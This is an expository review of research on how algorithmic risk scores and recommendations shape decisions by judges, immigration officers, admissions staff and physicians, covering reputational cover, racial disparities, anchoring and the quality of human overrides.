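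Decision makers may also follow recommendations simply out of obedience. Evans and Koulish (2020), the first researchers to obtain access to ICE's algorithm, argue in *Manipulating Risk* that it tied detention to the government's enforcement policy and not to the risk that a person would flee or harm someone. If so, an officer who saw a recommendation to detain was learning what the agency wanted.

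Yet ICE officers had not always followed the tool's recommendations. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, examined 1.4 million of the agency's assessments from 2012 to 2016. The Obama administration had hoped that the tool would nudge officers towards leniency, but they objected more often to low-risk ratings than to high-risk ones, even though they had to enter an explanation for each objection. To reduce the number of objections, the administration added, deleted and reweighted items in the tool, and the data include 19 versions of it. Over those years the rate of disagreement fell, partly because officials had moved the recommendations closer to what officers already wanted to do.

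Officers' disagreement also rose and fell while the tool stayed the same. In the year after the 2012 election, the share of cases in which they objected to one unchanged version dropped from 30 percent to a little over 15 percent. As the 2016 election approached, it climbed from about 4 percent to almost 14 percent. The officers' union had endorsed Donald Trump, and Koulish and Calvo treat the objections as partly political expression. So when the tool stopped recommending release in 2017, its advice moved closer to the officers' preferences. Some officers may have been glad to follow it, which would make the fall in releases a poor measure of how much a recommendation can pressure someone who disagrees.

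### Virginia's sex-offender tool

Virginia provides the best evidence that a recommendation can influence judges by giving them cover, even when they aren't obeying it. In the early 2000s the state added a risk assessment to its sentencing guidelines for sex offenders. A high score raised the top of the recommended sentence range. A low score left the range unchanged, because the purpose was to allow longer sentences for the most dangerous offenders. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges used the higher limit. Offenders whose scores were just above a cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than those just below it, and their sentences were 34 percent longer.

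But across all sex offenders, incarceration rates and sentence lengths fell after the state adopted the tool. Judges must have reduced sentences for low scorers by more than they increased them for high scorers, even though nothing in the guidelines suggested reductions.

Better information would not normally do this. A ranking that makes some people look more dangerous than average makes others look less dangerous, and if judges had been right about the average, the two changes should roughly cancel out. They did with Virginia's separate tool for nonviolent offenders. Judges may have overestimated the danger from sex offenders in general, and the scores may have corrected them. Stevenson and Doleac find this explanation less than satisfying, because the sex offender tool ranked offenders without giving any statistics on how many would reoffend.

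Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from political blame. Many of the judges they interviewed said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. A low score gives the judge a second opinion to point to if the person reoffends. Stevenson and Doleac call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after a prisoner who committed violent crimes while on a weekend release from a Massachusetts prison. Supporters of George H. W. Bush used the case in attack advertisements against the state's governor, Michael Dukakis, in the 1988 presidential campaign.

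The hypothesis fits the result well, and Virginia's judges have reason to worry about such attacks because they depend on the legislature for reappointment. But Stevenson and Doleac didn't test the hypothesis. They ran only a limited number of analyses on this tool because relatively few people are convicted of sex offences. They also couldn't check whether the lighter sentences led to more crime, because most of the offenders were still in prison when the follow-up period ended.

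Virginia's sentencing commission had singled out sex offenders for longer sentences, but on average they got shorter ones, so judges were not just carrying out the policy.

### Rival explanations

Obedience is a more serious alternative explanation in Kentucky, where judges moved in the direction that the legislature wanted. Many judges may think they ought to give weight to a recommendation in a statute, whether or not it protects them. Albright's results make one simple version of this unlikely. If a fifth of judges had decided to follow the law in every case, release without money bail would have risen most among riskier defendants, who usually had to post money. It would have risen by about 8 percentage points for defendants with a score of 0, since 60 percent of them were already getting it, and by about 16 points for defendants with a score of 13, since only 18 percent were. Albright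 instead estimates a larger increase for the safer group, 14.8 points for a score of 0 and 10.1 points for a score of 13. Judges apparently followed the advice more readily for people they already considered safe, so even if they were obeying the law, they were still weighing the risk.

Effort is harder to dismiss. Rejecting the recommendation took only a few words, but that could add up for judges who make the same kind of decision repeatedly. The requirement to give a reason may also influence judges through the risk of blame, because it makes them state a personal judgment that someone could later criticise. The requirement began on the same day as the recommendation and applied to the same defendants, so no comparison within Albright's data can separate the effects of the two.

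Defaults raise a similar problem. Stevenson and Doleac call Kentucky's recommendation a "presumptive default". It wasn't strictly a default, because no defendant was released automatically if the judge said nothing. But people can treat a suggested option as the normal one and feel they need to justify choosing anything else.

Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess modeled this idea formally in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022). In their model, a recommendation can change what decision makers want as well as what they believe, so that departing from it becomes undesirable in itself. They may want to avoid an audit, or they may use the recommendation as the baseline for measuring losses, which people dislike more than they value gains. A judge who releases a defendant against advice and turns out to be wrong may feel worse than one who never received advice.

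Reputational cover is therefore one of several motives that could lead a judge to follow a recommendation more than the facts justify. Fear of voters and fear of regret would both have this effect, and the resulting decisions would look the same in court records. The motive matters when choosing a remedy, because keeping judges' names out of the newspapers might help with fear of blame but would do nothing about private regret. McLaughlin and Spiess propose a remedy that doesn't depend on knowing the motive, which is to design algorithms that withhold their recommendation when the person is likely to decide well alone, so that there is no pressure to conform.

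Researchers could design a study to separate these motives. To test for cover, they could give some judges a recommendation that nobody else would ever see, which would provide the same information but no defence. To test for effort, they could ask judges for a short reason whichever way they decided. Kentucky did neither, and its records don't show what the officer and judge discussed on a given call. Albright could listen to only eight sample calls, which the state had posted on its website by 2019. The records also don't show how much blame judges expected or received, but other researchers have tested in experiments whether the public blames people less for following advice.

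Elections come closest to a natural test, because the information in a risk score doesn't improve as a vote approaches and rejecting the advice takes no more effort. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, bail judges followed more recommendations to detain just before they faced re-election. Fear of voters is the natural explanation, but that fear can make judges harsher even without an algorithm. Stevenson and Doleac cite earlier research showing that judges impose longer sentences close to re-election. A judge who had decided to be tough for a few weeks would agree with more recommendations to detain even without looking at them.

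### Cover for harsh decisions

In Kentucky and Virginia, cover seems to have made judges more lenient. A recommendation to detain would have the opposite effect in Albright's model. The judge in the earlier example asks for money when the risk of misconduct is above 12.5 percent. Suppose releasing someone against a recommendation to detain raises the penalty for a visible mistake from 4 to 6, because critics can now say the judge ignored a warning. The threshold falls to 0.5 ÷ 6, or about 8 percent. A defendant with a 10 percent risk, whom the judge would have released without the algorithm, now has to post money.

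Professionals outside the courts describe the same pressure. Albright quotes a school therapist who wondered how anyone could let a person go after a tool had rated them high risk. The pressure is stronger when the recommendation is to detain, because needless detentions are so hard to see. Detaining someone was already unlikely to cause trouble for the decision maker, and the recommendation gives further protection while making release riskier for them. It therefore adds to the usual bias towards harshness, which Kentucky's recommendation worked against.

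The cut-off also determines which releases get cover. If legislators had set it at 10, judges would have had no cover for releasing people with between 10 and 13 points, although the predictions for those people would have been the same. McKay suggests that recommendations matter most where policymakers and front-line staff have different incentives. A legislature that pays for crowded jails can use recommendations to make judges less afraid to release people. An agency that wants more detention can also use them to get it, as ICE did.

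A machine can also make mistakes worse for the person who makes them, without giving any advice beforehand. David Almog and colleagues studied tennis umpires in *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (2024), which Albright cites as related work. Top tournaments had begun to let players challenge a call and have it checked by Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks the ball and shows the result to everyone in the stadium. Hawk-Eye gives its answer only after the umpire has made the call, so it can't have informed the call, but it added the prospect of a public correction. Umpires made fewer mistakes overall after its introduction. They also became more likely to call balls in, so a larger share of their remaining mistakes came from letting play continue when the ball was out, rather than from stopping a rally when the ball was good.

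## For whom do judges set the recommendation aside?

Kentucky's recommendation was the same for every defendant with the same risk score, but it affected white and Black defendants differently. In the March 2024 draft of her study, Albright estimates that it raised release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, judges released about 31 percent of white defendants and 30 percent of Black defendants without money bail.

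Black defendants had slightly higher risk scores on average than white defendants, 6.4 compared with 5.3. Before judges were given the recommendation, the two groups were almost equally likely to avoid money bail. If the recommendation alone had decided bail, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid it. With judges making the decisions and the recommendation in front of them, the actual gap after the law was 9.3 points.

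A tool that treats everyone with the same score alike can still widen a disparity if people follow its recommendations more often for some groups than for others. A new recommendation changes many decisions at once, and it changes more of them for the group where people follow it more often.

### Kentucky's gap lay mostly between judges

Albright's results suggest that the racial gap in Kentucky came mainly from differences between counties, rather than from judges trusting a low score less when the defendant was Black. In over half of the state's counties, fewer than 5 percent of defendants are Black, while in a handful more than 30 percent are. If judges in the mostly white counties followed the recommendation more often, white defendants would gain more than Black defendants across the state.

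Suppose a rural judge responds to the law by raising the release rate for all defendants by 20 percentage points, and a city judge raises it by 5 points. If 80 percent of white defendants and 20 percent of Black defendants go before the rural judge, and the rest go before the city judge, the release rate rises by 17 points for white defendants (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5) and by 8 points for Black defendants (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5), although neither judge treats anyone differently because of race.

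When Albright accounted for differences in how individual judges responded to the law, the racial difference in its effect shrank by about three quarters, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Judges whose caseloads had 10 percentage points more Black defendants had a response to the recommendation that was about 4 points smaller.

She suggests that judges may expect less political cover for leniency in racially mixed places. That would fit her theory of reputational cover, but she has no direct evidence of what the judges expected. The pattern remained when she checked other explanations, including judges' experience, contested elections and local crime rates. However, it was no longer statistically significant once she accounted for whether a county was rural, so it may partly reflect a difference between rural and urban counties.

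Albright had already reported a widening racial gap in a 2019 paper. According to Stevenson and Doleac, Albright in that paper and Stevenson in a separate study of the Kentucky law both traced the gap largely to regional differences in how much judges adopted the reform. The April 2025 version of Albright's study omits the racial result from its abstract, outline and conclusion, which focus on the average effect of recommendations. The omission does not amount to a retraction, and Stevenson's work supports the result. But both researchers studied the same Kentucky reform, so their agreement is weak evidence about other places.

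How to close the gap depends on its source. An audit that checked each Kentucky judge for bias would find little, and the statewide gap would remain.

### New York City's judges count the same facts twice

In New York City, the pretrial tool recommends release without bail for nearly the same share of each racial group. Judges do not follow it equally. Data Collaborative for Justice found that in violent felony cases they followed only 30 percent of release recommendations, with large racial differences:

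| People charged with violent felonies | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended release | 78% | 78% | 77% |
| Judge followed that recommendation | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| Judge set bail or ordered detention despite it | 44% | 39% | 29% |

Data Collaborative for Justice links these differences to the weight judges give certain risk factors. Judges were less likely to follow a release recommendation when someone had earlier warrants or convictions, or no stable home. The tool's score already included criminal history and living situation. Someone with an old conviction can therefore get a worse score, still be recommended for release, and then be denied it because the judge counts the same conviction again. Because these factors are more common in some racial groups than others, the double counting produces a racial gap even if the judge doesn't consider race.

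The figures don't show that the tool made New York's disparities worse, because they include no comparison with decisions made without it. Some of the gap could arise because people who get a release recommendation have different scores, and because "violent felony" covers charges of very different seriousness. Where a person is charged also matters, because judges in some boroughs follow the tool much more often than judges in others.

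### Virginia's judges spared the young

Judges' discretion to set aside Virginia's risk assessment for nonviolent offenders narrowed one disparity and possibly widened another. The state introduced the assessment in July 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences whose sentencing guidelines called for jail or prison. Legislators wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, so the state's sentencing commission chose a cut-off that selected the quarter with the lowest scores. A ticked box on the cover sheet marked these offenders "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which meant probation or, for those facing prison, possibly a shorter jail term.

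In their 2019 draft, Stevenson and Doleac estimate that people who scored just low enough to get the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than people who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. But judges diverted only 44 percent of those with the recommendation from the sentence in the guidelines. This share fell over time, and within a few years the difference at the cut-off had largely disappeared.

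Overall incarceration did not fall. Judges became more lenient towards people with the recommendation and harsher towards people without it, and the two changes cancelled out. They apparently treated an empty box as a reason for jail, although the state had designed the tool only to reduce sentences. (Its separate tool for sex offenders, designed only to increase them, also had effects in both directions.)

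Stevenson and Doleac found no reliable fall in reoffending, even though jailing riskier people in place of safer ones should at least have reduced crime. Their main estimate was a rise of about one percentage point in new felony convictions within three years. The version they published in 2024 also found no detectable gain in public safety and no reduction in incarceration.

Age is part of the explanation. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while having been incarcerated five or more times as an adult added only 9. Young people reoffend more often, but judges have traditionally punished them less because they consider them less culpable. In the 2019 draft, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older defendants with the same score and the same guideline sentence, whether or not the defendants had the recommendation.

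After the tool was introduced, young defendants' chance of incarceration still rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac then simulated full compliance. They gave everyone below the cut-off a sentence without jail or prison, and everyone above it the sentence that their score and guidelines predicted, ignoring all other facts. In this simulation, the relative increase for young defendants was 15 points, so judges had prevented nearly three quarters of it by departing from the tool. The 2024 version describes a similar trade-off, in which strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences.

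The results on race are less clear. Across all courts, Stevenson and Doleac detected no change in racial disparities, though they could not rule out a 12 percent rise in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. Among the half of judges whose decisions changed most at the cut-off, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17 percent and their chance of incarceration by about 4 percentage points, both relative to white defendants, though the incarceration estimate is less certain.

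Some of that increase came from the scores. Among people whose guidelines called for prison, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to count as low risk than Black defendants with the same guideline sentence. The rest came from judges' exceptions. When a score was too high for the recommendation, judges were about 3 points less likely to divert a Black defendant than a white defendant with the same score and guideline sentence, a substantial difference given that they diverted only 16 percent of this high-scoring group. Among people who had the recommendation, diversion rates showed no clear racial difference.

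Stevenson and Doleac treat the result for the most responsive judges as a warning and hesitate to generalise from it, since those judges may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Removing discretion would not clearly have been fairer either. In the simulation where judges always followed the recommendation, Black defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 3.7 points relative to white defendants'. The increase shrank and became statistically insignificant when Stevenson and Doleac assumed that people facing prison would get a short jail term instead of no jail.

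### A score can turn an excuse into a danger sign

Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan tested whether a defendant's social class changes how judges respond to a risk assessment. They asked 340 judges with sentencing experience to sentence a fictional man convicted of a drug offence. They randomly varied whether he was a casual construction worker who had dropped out of high school or a computer technician with a degree, and whether the file included a risk assessment, and kept everything else the same. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* summarises their results, published in 2020.

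Without the assessment, judges were less likely to incarcerate the poorer man than the richer one (45.8 percent versus 59.5 percent). With it, they were more likely to incarcerate the poorer man (61.2 percent versus 44.4 percent). The same risk information made judges harsher towards the poorer man and more lenient towards the richer one.

The researchers think that judges may see poverty as a partial excuse when they consider blame, but as a sign of future crime when they consider risk. The risk assessment may have shifted judges' attention from blame to risk. This remains an interpretation because the experiment didn't measure what the judges were thinking, but the random assignment makes it hard to attribute the reversal to anything other than the assessment.

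The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers chose a case with a moderate to high risk, where a judge could reasonably order either probation or incarceration. They warn that the effect is probably weaker in real courtrooms, where judges have fuller files and meet the people involved.

### Judges cite the score when it supports them

Judges can also decide first and then consider whether the score is useful. The sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in 2022 and 2023 for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*. Many said they relied on scores in some cases and dismissed them in others, often depending on their view of the charge.

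A judge whom Esthappan calls Garcia said she would reject the strict conditions the tool supported for a defendant it rated high risk, such as a 62-year-old with a long record and a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine. Esthappan also watched her order detention for a man with a low score, interrupting his lawyer to do so. The man was charged over a gun with an extended magazine, and she said the charge outweighed the score. Another judge, Miller, advised following the tool closely when planning to release someone without money bail, because it was "going to be more accurate than your gut", but thought judges sometimes needed to depart from it in other cases.

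Judges also use scores to explain their decisions. Judge Hall admitted to sometimes citing a low score to justify a release that the victim opposed. Many hearings opened with a statement that a validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. When a score was inconvenient, judges habitually said they were ruling "despite" it and gave a brief moral assessment of the case.

Esthappan argues that this freedom favours harshness, because only departures towards leniency are politically risky. The interviews can't show how often any of this happens or whether it differs by race. Some of the selectivity may reduce disparities, since many judges distrusted high scores based on old criminal records, which they saw as possible stand-ins for race and poverty.

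### The Dutch experiments

If judges follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, other officials might too. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested this in the Netherlands with an invented school board. Participants had to choose which of three new teachers would lose her job. They saw a written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her future performance. Some read that the score came from an algorithm, and others that it came from consultants. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which source to trust.

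The first experiment, with 605 members of the public, found that people did not defer to a machine more than to a human expert. About 12 percent dismissed the teacher with the lowest score, whether the score came from the machine or the expert.

In the second, the researchers gave that teacher either a typical Dutch surname or a common Moroccan one. Among 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3 percent dismissed her when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6 percent when she had the Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc count this as evidence that people defer selectively to both algorithms and consultants, but the evidence for algorithms is thin. Nearly all of the difference came from participants who believed consultants had produced the score. When the score came from an algorithm, the figures were 11.6 and 10.6 percent. Even the combined result is statistically significant at the usual threshold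 only in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction.

The third experiment, in February 2021, reversed the result. Among 1,203 Dutch civil servants, 5.0 percent dismissed the low-scoring teacher when she had a Moroccan name and 8.3 percent when she had a Dutch name. The civil servants were also less likely to follow the score when it came from an algorithm.

A month earlier, the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used a learning algorithm to choose benefit claims for closer checks, and nationality was one of its inputs. Officials wrongly accused large numbers of families of fraud, many with Moroccan, Turkish or Antillean origins. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. They acknowledge that people taking a survey from a government-linked panel may also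 have wanted to appear unprejudiced. The experiment can't separate these explanations or show how long any change lasted.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc regard the scandal as an example of selective deference. But the algorithm was biased, so officials could have harmed minority families just by following every recommendation. Showing selective deference would require evidence that officials followed the algorithm's warnings more often for minority families than for others with the same score. The researchers also cite Kentucky as a sign of biased processing, although most of the gap there came from differences between judges.

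Two American experiments that they cite provide better support. Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict reoffending, and participants followed an algorithm more closely when it rated a Black defendant high risk or a white defendant low risk. The experiments didn't compare algorithms with human advice, so they don't show that algorithms are any worse in this respect than a colleague's opinion.

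### Telling mercy from bias

Judges may have a good reason to depart from a recommendation for one kind of defendant, because a risk score predicts future crime, while a sentence also has to reflect how much blame the person deserves. Stevenson and Doleac note that every American state has a separate justice system for people below a certain age, usually 18, and that some states have extended special treatment to people in their early twenties. A judge who spares a 20-year-old with a high score is probably applying this tradition rather than misjudging the risk. On this view, judges did not follow Virginia's tool partly because it failed to reflect what sentencing is for.

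The reply is persuasive for age but not for race, which no judge may treat as a reason for punishment. Most real overrides are harder to classify, because legitimate considerations can produce a racial gap and a biased judge can also cite them.

Judges may have known something about risk that the tool missed. To test this, Stevenson and Doleac built their own prediction model, using more of the criminal record, and checked whether it explained which defendants judges chose to divert. It did not, which suggests that judges were pursuing other aims. But the model couldn't include what a judge learns in the courtroom. Prosecutors also negotiate many of Virginia's sentences in plea deals, so some of the choices in the data were theirs.

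Judges' reasons can also be tested for consistency. If leniency towards the young is mercy, judges should show it equally to young Black and young white defendants with the same scores and offences. Skeem and her colleagues' experiment provides a similar check on poverty. Judges may reasonably treat hardship as a partial excuse, but it is hard to defend doing so only until they see a risk score, and then treating hardship as a danger the score missed. To study the double counting in New York, researchers could tell some randomly chosen judges exactly which facts the tool had already considered. If the racial gap shrank, much of it would have come from a misunderstanding and not from any view about what people deserved.

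Outcomes after release can also reveal a double standard. If judges require stronger evidence of safety from Black defendants, the Black defendants they narrowly decide to release should reoffend or miss court less often than the white defendants they narrowly decide to release. Comparing all released defendants would not be enough, because one group may have a larger share of very safe people.

This test works only where preventing crime or missed court dates is the sole aim. A sentencing judge who spares young defendants out of mercy knowingly accepts more reoffending, so those defendants would appear to benefit from a double standard even if the judge's reasons were sound. Bail is different because its legal purpose is to secure court appearance and public safety. Stevenson and Doleac expect bail judges to be reluctant to jail young people too, but the argument that young people are less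 to blame has much less legal support in bail decisions.

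## Does seeing the score change what people think for themselves?

Court records show what a judge decided, but not how risky the judge thought the defendant was. To learn whether an algorithm changes people's own opinions, researchers have to ask for those opinions both with and without the algorithm's output. Most researchers have asked members of the public who do short online tasks for pay. Two studies published in 2026 tested professionals; one found no detectable effect, and the other found a large one.

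### Telling anchoring from learning

People should change their minds when they receive good information. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 20 percent chance of missing court, and a tool that is about as accurate as the judge puts the chance at 40 percent. Moving to 30 percent is sensible. But a judge who drifted towards the tool's number without thinking about it could also end up at 30 percent.

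Suppose the clerk who filled in the form made a mistake, and the correct score was 20 percent. The judge's extra 10 points came from a number that held no information about the defendant. The judge was wrong but not unreasonable, because there was no reason to doubt the form. If the clerk phones to correct the mistake, the judge should return to 20 percent. If the judge settles on 24 percent instead, the remaining 4 points are anchoring in the strictest sense, because the judge now knows that the original score was wrong.

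To distinguish anchoring from learning, an experiment has to show people an erroneous or arbitrary score and give them some way to recognize it as such, because an accurate score moves people in the same direction whether they anchor on it or learn from it. Few experiments on risk scores do this.

### Crowd workers and accurate scores

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, had 554 online workers read short profiles of 25 American defendants each. The workers estimated the chance that each defendant, if released, would miss court or face a new arrest before trial, and they earned more for accurate estimates. In this experiment, from June 2018, 304 of them also saw the prediction of a machine-learning tool that used five facts, such as age and prior arrests. Green and Chen measured the score's influence by comparing the two groups' average estimates for the same defendant:

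Influence = (estimate with the score − estimate without it) / (score − estimate without it)

For the judge who moved from 20 to 30 percent after seeing a score of 40 percent, the score's influence would be 0.5. The average in the experiment was 0.61, so the workers gave the score more weight than their own judgment. Most of this looks like learning, because their estimates became more accurate with the score. The tool alone was even more accurate, so they would have done better on average by copying it.

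The racial difference in how closely people followed the score is harder to explain this way. When the score was higher than the unaided estimate, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) looked for a similar difference in a study of 531 online workers, *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, and did not find it. They also reviewed earlier experiments, including one on anchoring by Vaccaro and Waldo (2019), who showed people a banded risk score instead of a percentage. Fogliato and colleagues reported that studies of this kind generally found that the tool improved people's predictions slightly or not at all.

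### A change in how people weigh risk

A score might change people's decisions without changing their estimates of risk, by making risk seem more important than other considerations. The experiment in which judges sentenced a richer or a poorer man couldn't test this, because the judges could have changed either their estimate of the risk or the weight they gave it.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tried to separate how people judge risk from how they make decisions. In May 2020, they had some online workers predict risk and others make decisions, about either bail or government loans for home improvements. There were 2,140 workers in total, and some in each group saw a machine-learning tool's prediction while others did not. Green and Chen used the average prediction for each case to estimate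 how risky the people making decisions thought it was. They didn't ask the same people for both a prediction and a decision, because asking for a prediction would have drawn attention to risk.

In the bail cases, people who saw the score reacted more strongly to risk. When the perceived risk was 30 percent, the score made them about 6 percentage points less likely to detain the defendant. When it was 60 percent, the score made them about 9 points more likely to do so. In a simulation based on these results, this stronger reaction to risk lowered detention overall but widened the gap between Black and white defendants by 1.9 points.

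For loans, the tool cut the average perceived risk of default from 38.5 to 24.3 percent, yet people rejected about as many applicants with the score (23.1 percent) as without it (22.1 percent). Green and Chen conclude that the score made people more cautious, which cancelled out the benefit of the lower estimates.

Another possible reading is that people without a score don't know what percentage to put on a risk, and the tool taught them to write down lower numbers without making the applicants seem any safer. The people who decided on loans never wrote down a number, so nobody observed what they believed. Either way, they had little insight into the score's effect. Those who saw it expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who didn't.

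### Wrong and arbitrary numbers in professional hands

Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied the sentencing errors mentioned earlier, which are a real version of the clerk's mistake. They were arithmetic mistakes on the worksheets that courts use to calculate a recommended sentence from an offence and a criminal record. Such mistakes contain no information about the crime, so judges can't have learned anything from them.

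Fogliato and colleagues cite the study as evidence that anchoring affects judges. It is better evidence than the laboratory work that a wrong number can change a real sentence, but it doesn't separate anchoring from other explanations. A judge who didn't notice the error had good reason to trust the worksheet, apart from any wish for protection from blame. Lawyers could also have negotiated a plea deal from the same worksheet, so the error could have affected the sentence before the judge saw it.

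An experiment in college admissions suggests the opposite. At a selective American university in 2021–22, admissions officers read each application alongside a score from 1 to 10 that predicted the applicant's chance of admission from the university's past decisions. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two models of similar accuracy and randomly chose which model's score to show for each of 19,545 applications. For the 73 percent of applicants whose two scores differed, chance determined whether the officer saw the higher or the lower one.

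Showing the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Applicants with higher scores were still admitted much more often, whichever model produced the score. This was mostly because the scores reflected the same qualities in the applications that officers were responding to.

The result is less reassuring than it first appears. Only about 4 percent of the applicants with differing scores got in, so an effect at the top of the margin of error, which runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, would raise an applicant's chances by more than a quarter. Both scores were also informative, so an officer who trusted them would have had good reason to respond to a higher one. If the true effect is close to zero, the officers resisted anchoring but also gave the score very little weight as evidence.

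### Judging before seeing the advice

The usual remedy for anchoring is to have people record their own estimate before they see the algorithm's. Fogliato and colleagues tested this by asking workers to estimate the chance that real offenders from Pennsylvania would be rearrested within three years of release. About half the workers saw the tool's estimate with the offender's profile. The others gave their own estimate first, then saw the tool's and could revise their own.

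Workers who judged before seeing the tool's score started out an average of 18.8 percentage points away from it. After revising, they were 13.3 points away, while workers who saw the score from the start were 16.1 points away. Judging first was meant to reduce the tool's influence, but it increased it. Perhaps seeing the two numbers one after the other made the disagreement harder to ignore, or workers who were invited to revise thought they were expected to. Both groups were equally accurate. In another 2019 experiment, by Green and Chen, people who recorded their own view first predicted more accurately, so the findings on crowd workers conflict.

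*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) reports a trial run in 2023 and 2024 with 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from what they believed was an AI system that had been 96 percent accurate in testing. The researchers had set the advice by hand, so that it was right in nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten.

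Participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first ten cases to 58 percent in the last ten. Afterwards, only six people mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 did.

| Study and measure | Advice first | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues: average distance from the tool's estimate | 16.1 points | 13.3 points |
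| Fogliato and colleagues: accuracy of yes-or-no predictions | 57.4% | 57.6% |
| Schlicker and colleagues: accuracy when all the advice was wrong | 64.6% | 52.1% |

In the last ten cases, every wrong answer matched the system's advice. People who saw the advice first gave that answer 35 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for people who judged first. Each group had 24 people and scores varied widely, so the gap has a standard error of about 7 points and could be due to chance. Judging first did not help in this trial, and the evidence that it did harm is weak.

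Doctors accepted wrong advice at similar rates two decades earlier. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule a computer's incorrect advice in 33 to 48 percent of cases.

The judge-first group's initial answers help explain why the remedy failed. Before seeing the advice, these physicians were about as accurate at the end of the trial as at the beginning. Their final answers got worse because they gave up correct judgments after seeing incorrect advice. Recording a view first can keep the advice from shaping a person's first impression, but the person can still abandon that impression once they see the advice.

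The physicians also became less confident in their own first answers as the trial went on, although those answers did not become less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the system's advertised accuracy led physicians to doubt themselves when they should have doubted the system.

Recording a first view may still be useful because an agency that keeps both answers can see how often its staff change their minds and in which direction, which it can't learn from override rates. Recording a first view may also make people more aware of the tool's effect on them. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, workers who judged first reported revising their estimates in 59 percent of cases, compared with 36 percent for the others.

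### When the pull is strong

The admissions officers had more to rely on besides the score than the physicians did. The officers had essays, recommendation letters and a familiar routine, while the physicians had one recording, two visual displays of it and a few facts about the patient. Only one in six of the physicians had used digital recordings of this kind before. Lee and colleagues cite research finding that child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who also had information beyond the score, were less likely to follow it when it was wrong.

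Difficulty alone doesn't seem to be enough to make people rely more on a score. The two admissions models' scores differed most for applicants in the middle of the range, where the decision was least clear, yet the choice of score made no detectable difference. Even when a decision is close, a detailed file gives a person other grounds for choosing. A score probably has the most influence when the case is hard and the person has little else to go on.

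People need feedback to learn how good their own judgment is before they can decide how much to trust a score. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, workers had a realistic sense of their accuracy only in the first stage, when they learned after each case whether the offender had returned to custody or stayed free of arrest. In Green and Chen's 2018 experiment, the more confident workers were less accurate. Bail judges get feedback only on the people they release.

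The evidence on time pressure is weaker. The workers in Fogliato and colleagues' study spent a median of 10 seconds on each case, and the study found no anchoring, even after excluding the fastest answers. The physicians could replay each recording as often as they liked but still followed wrong advice. None of these experiments varied time pressure, though it may well make anchoring worse.

A score ought to strongly influence a judge in a bail hearing that lasts a few minutes, with a short description of the defendant and only partial feedback. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making (2020)* sets out a method for testing this in a real court, using a trial that randomly varied whether a judge received pretrial risk scores. Lee and colleagues summarise the result as little overall effect on the judge's decisions. That is evidence against a large effect in one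 direction, though opposite effects on decisions about different defendants could have cancelled out.

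## Are human overrides better than the algorithm's advice?

A judge who rejects a recommendation may know something the algorithm leaves out, or may be making the kind of mistake the tool is meant to prevent. Two studies of American bail decisions examine which is more common, and their results seem to conflict. In a mid-Atlantic city, most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but in Dane County, Wisconsin, human decisions did better than the algorithm's recommendations. Both studies concern simple points-based tools that courts used between 2016 and 2020.

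### The outcomes nobody sees

Nobody knows how detained defendants would have behaved if released, so court records lack those outcomes. This complicates any comparison of a judge's decisions with an algorithm's advice, because following the advice would have freed some of the people the judge detained.

Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80, of whom 12 miss court or are arrested again, a misconduct rate of 15 percent. Releasing the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have freed 70 of the same people and 10 whom the judge detained. The misconduct rate under that rule depends partly on how those 10 would have behaved if released, which is unknown because they were detained.

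Guessing how detained people would have behaved if released doesn't help much, because the result depends heavily on the guess. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) calculated that 98 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm if every detained person would have behaved well, but none did if all of them would have misbehaved.

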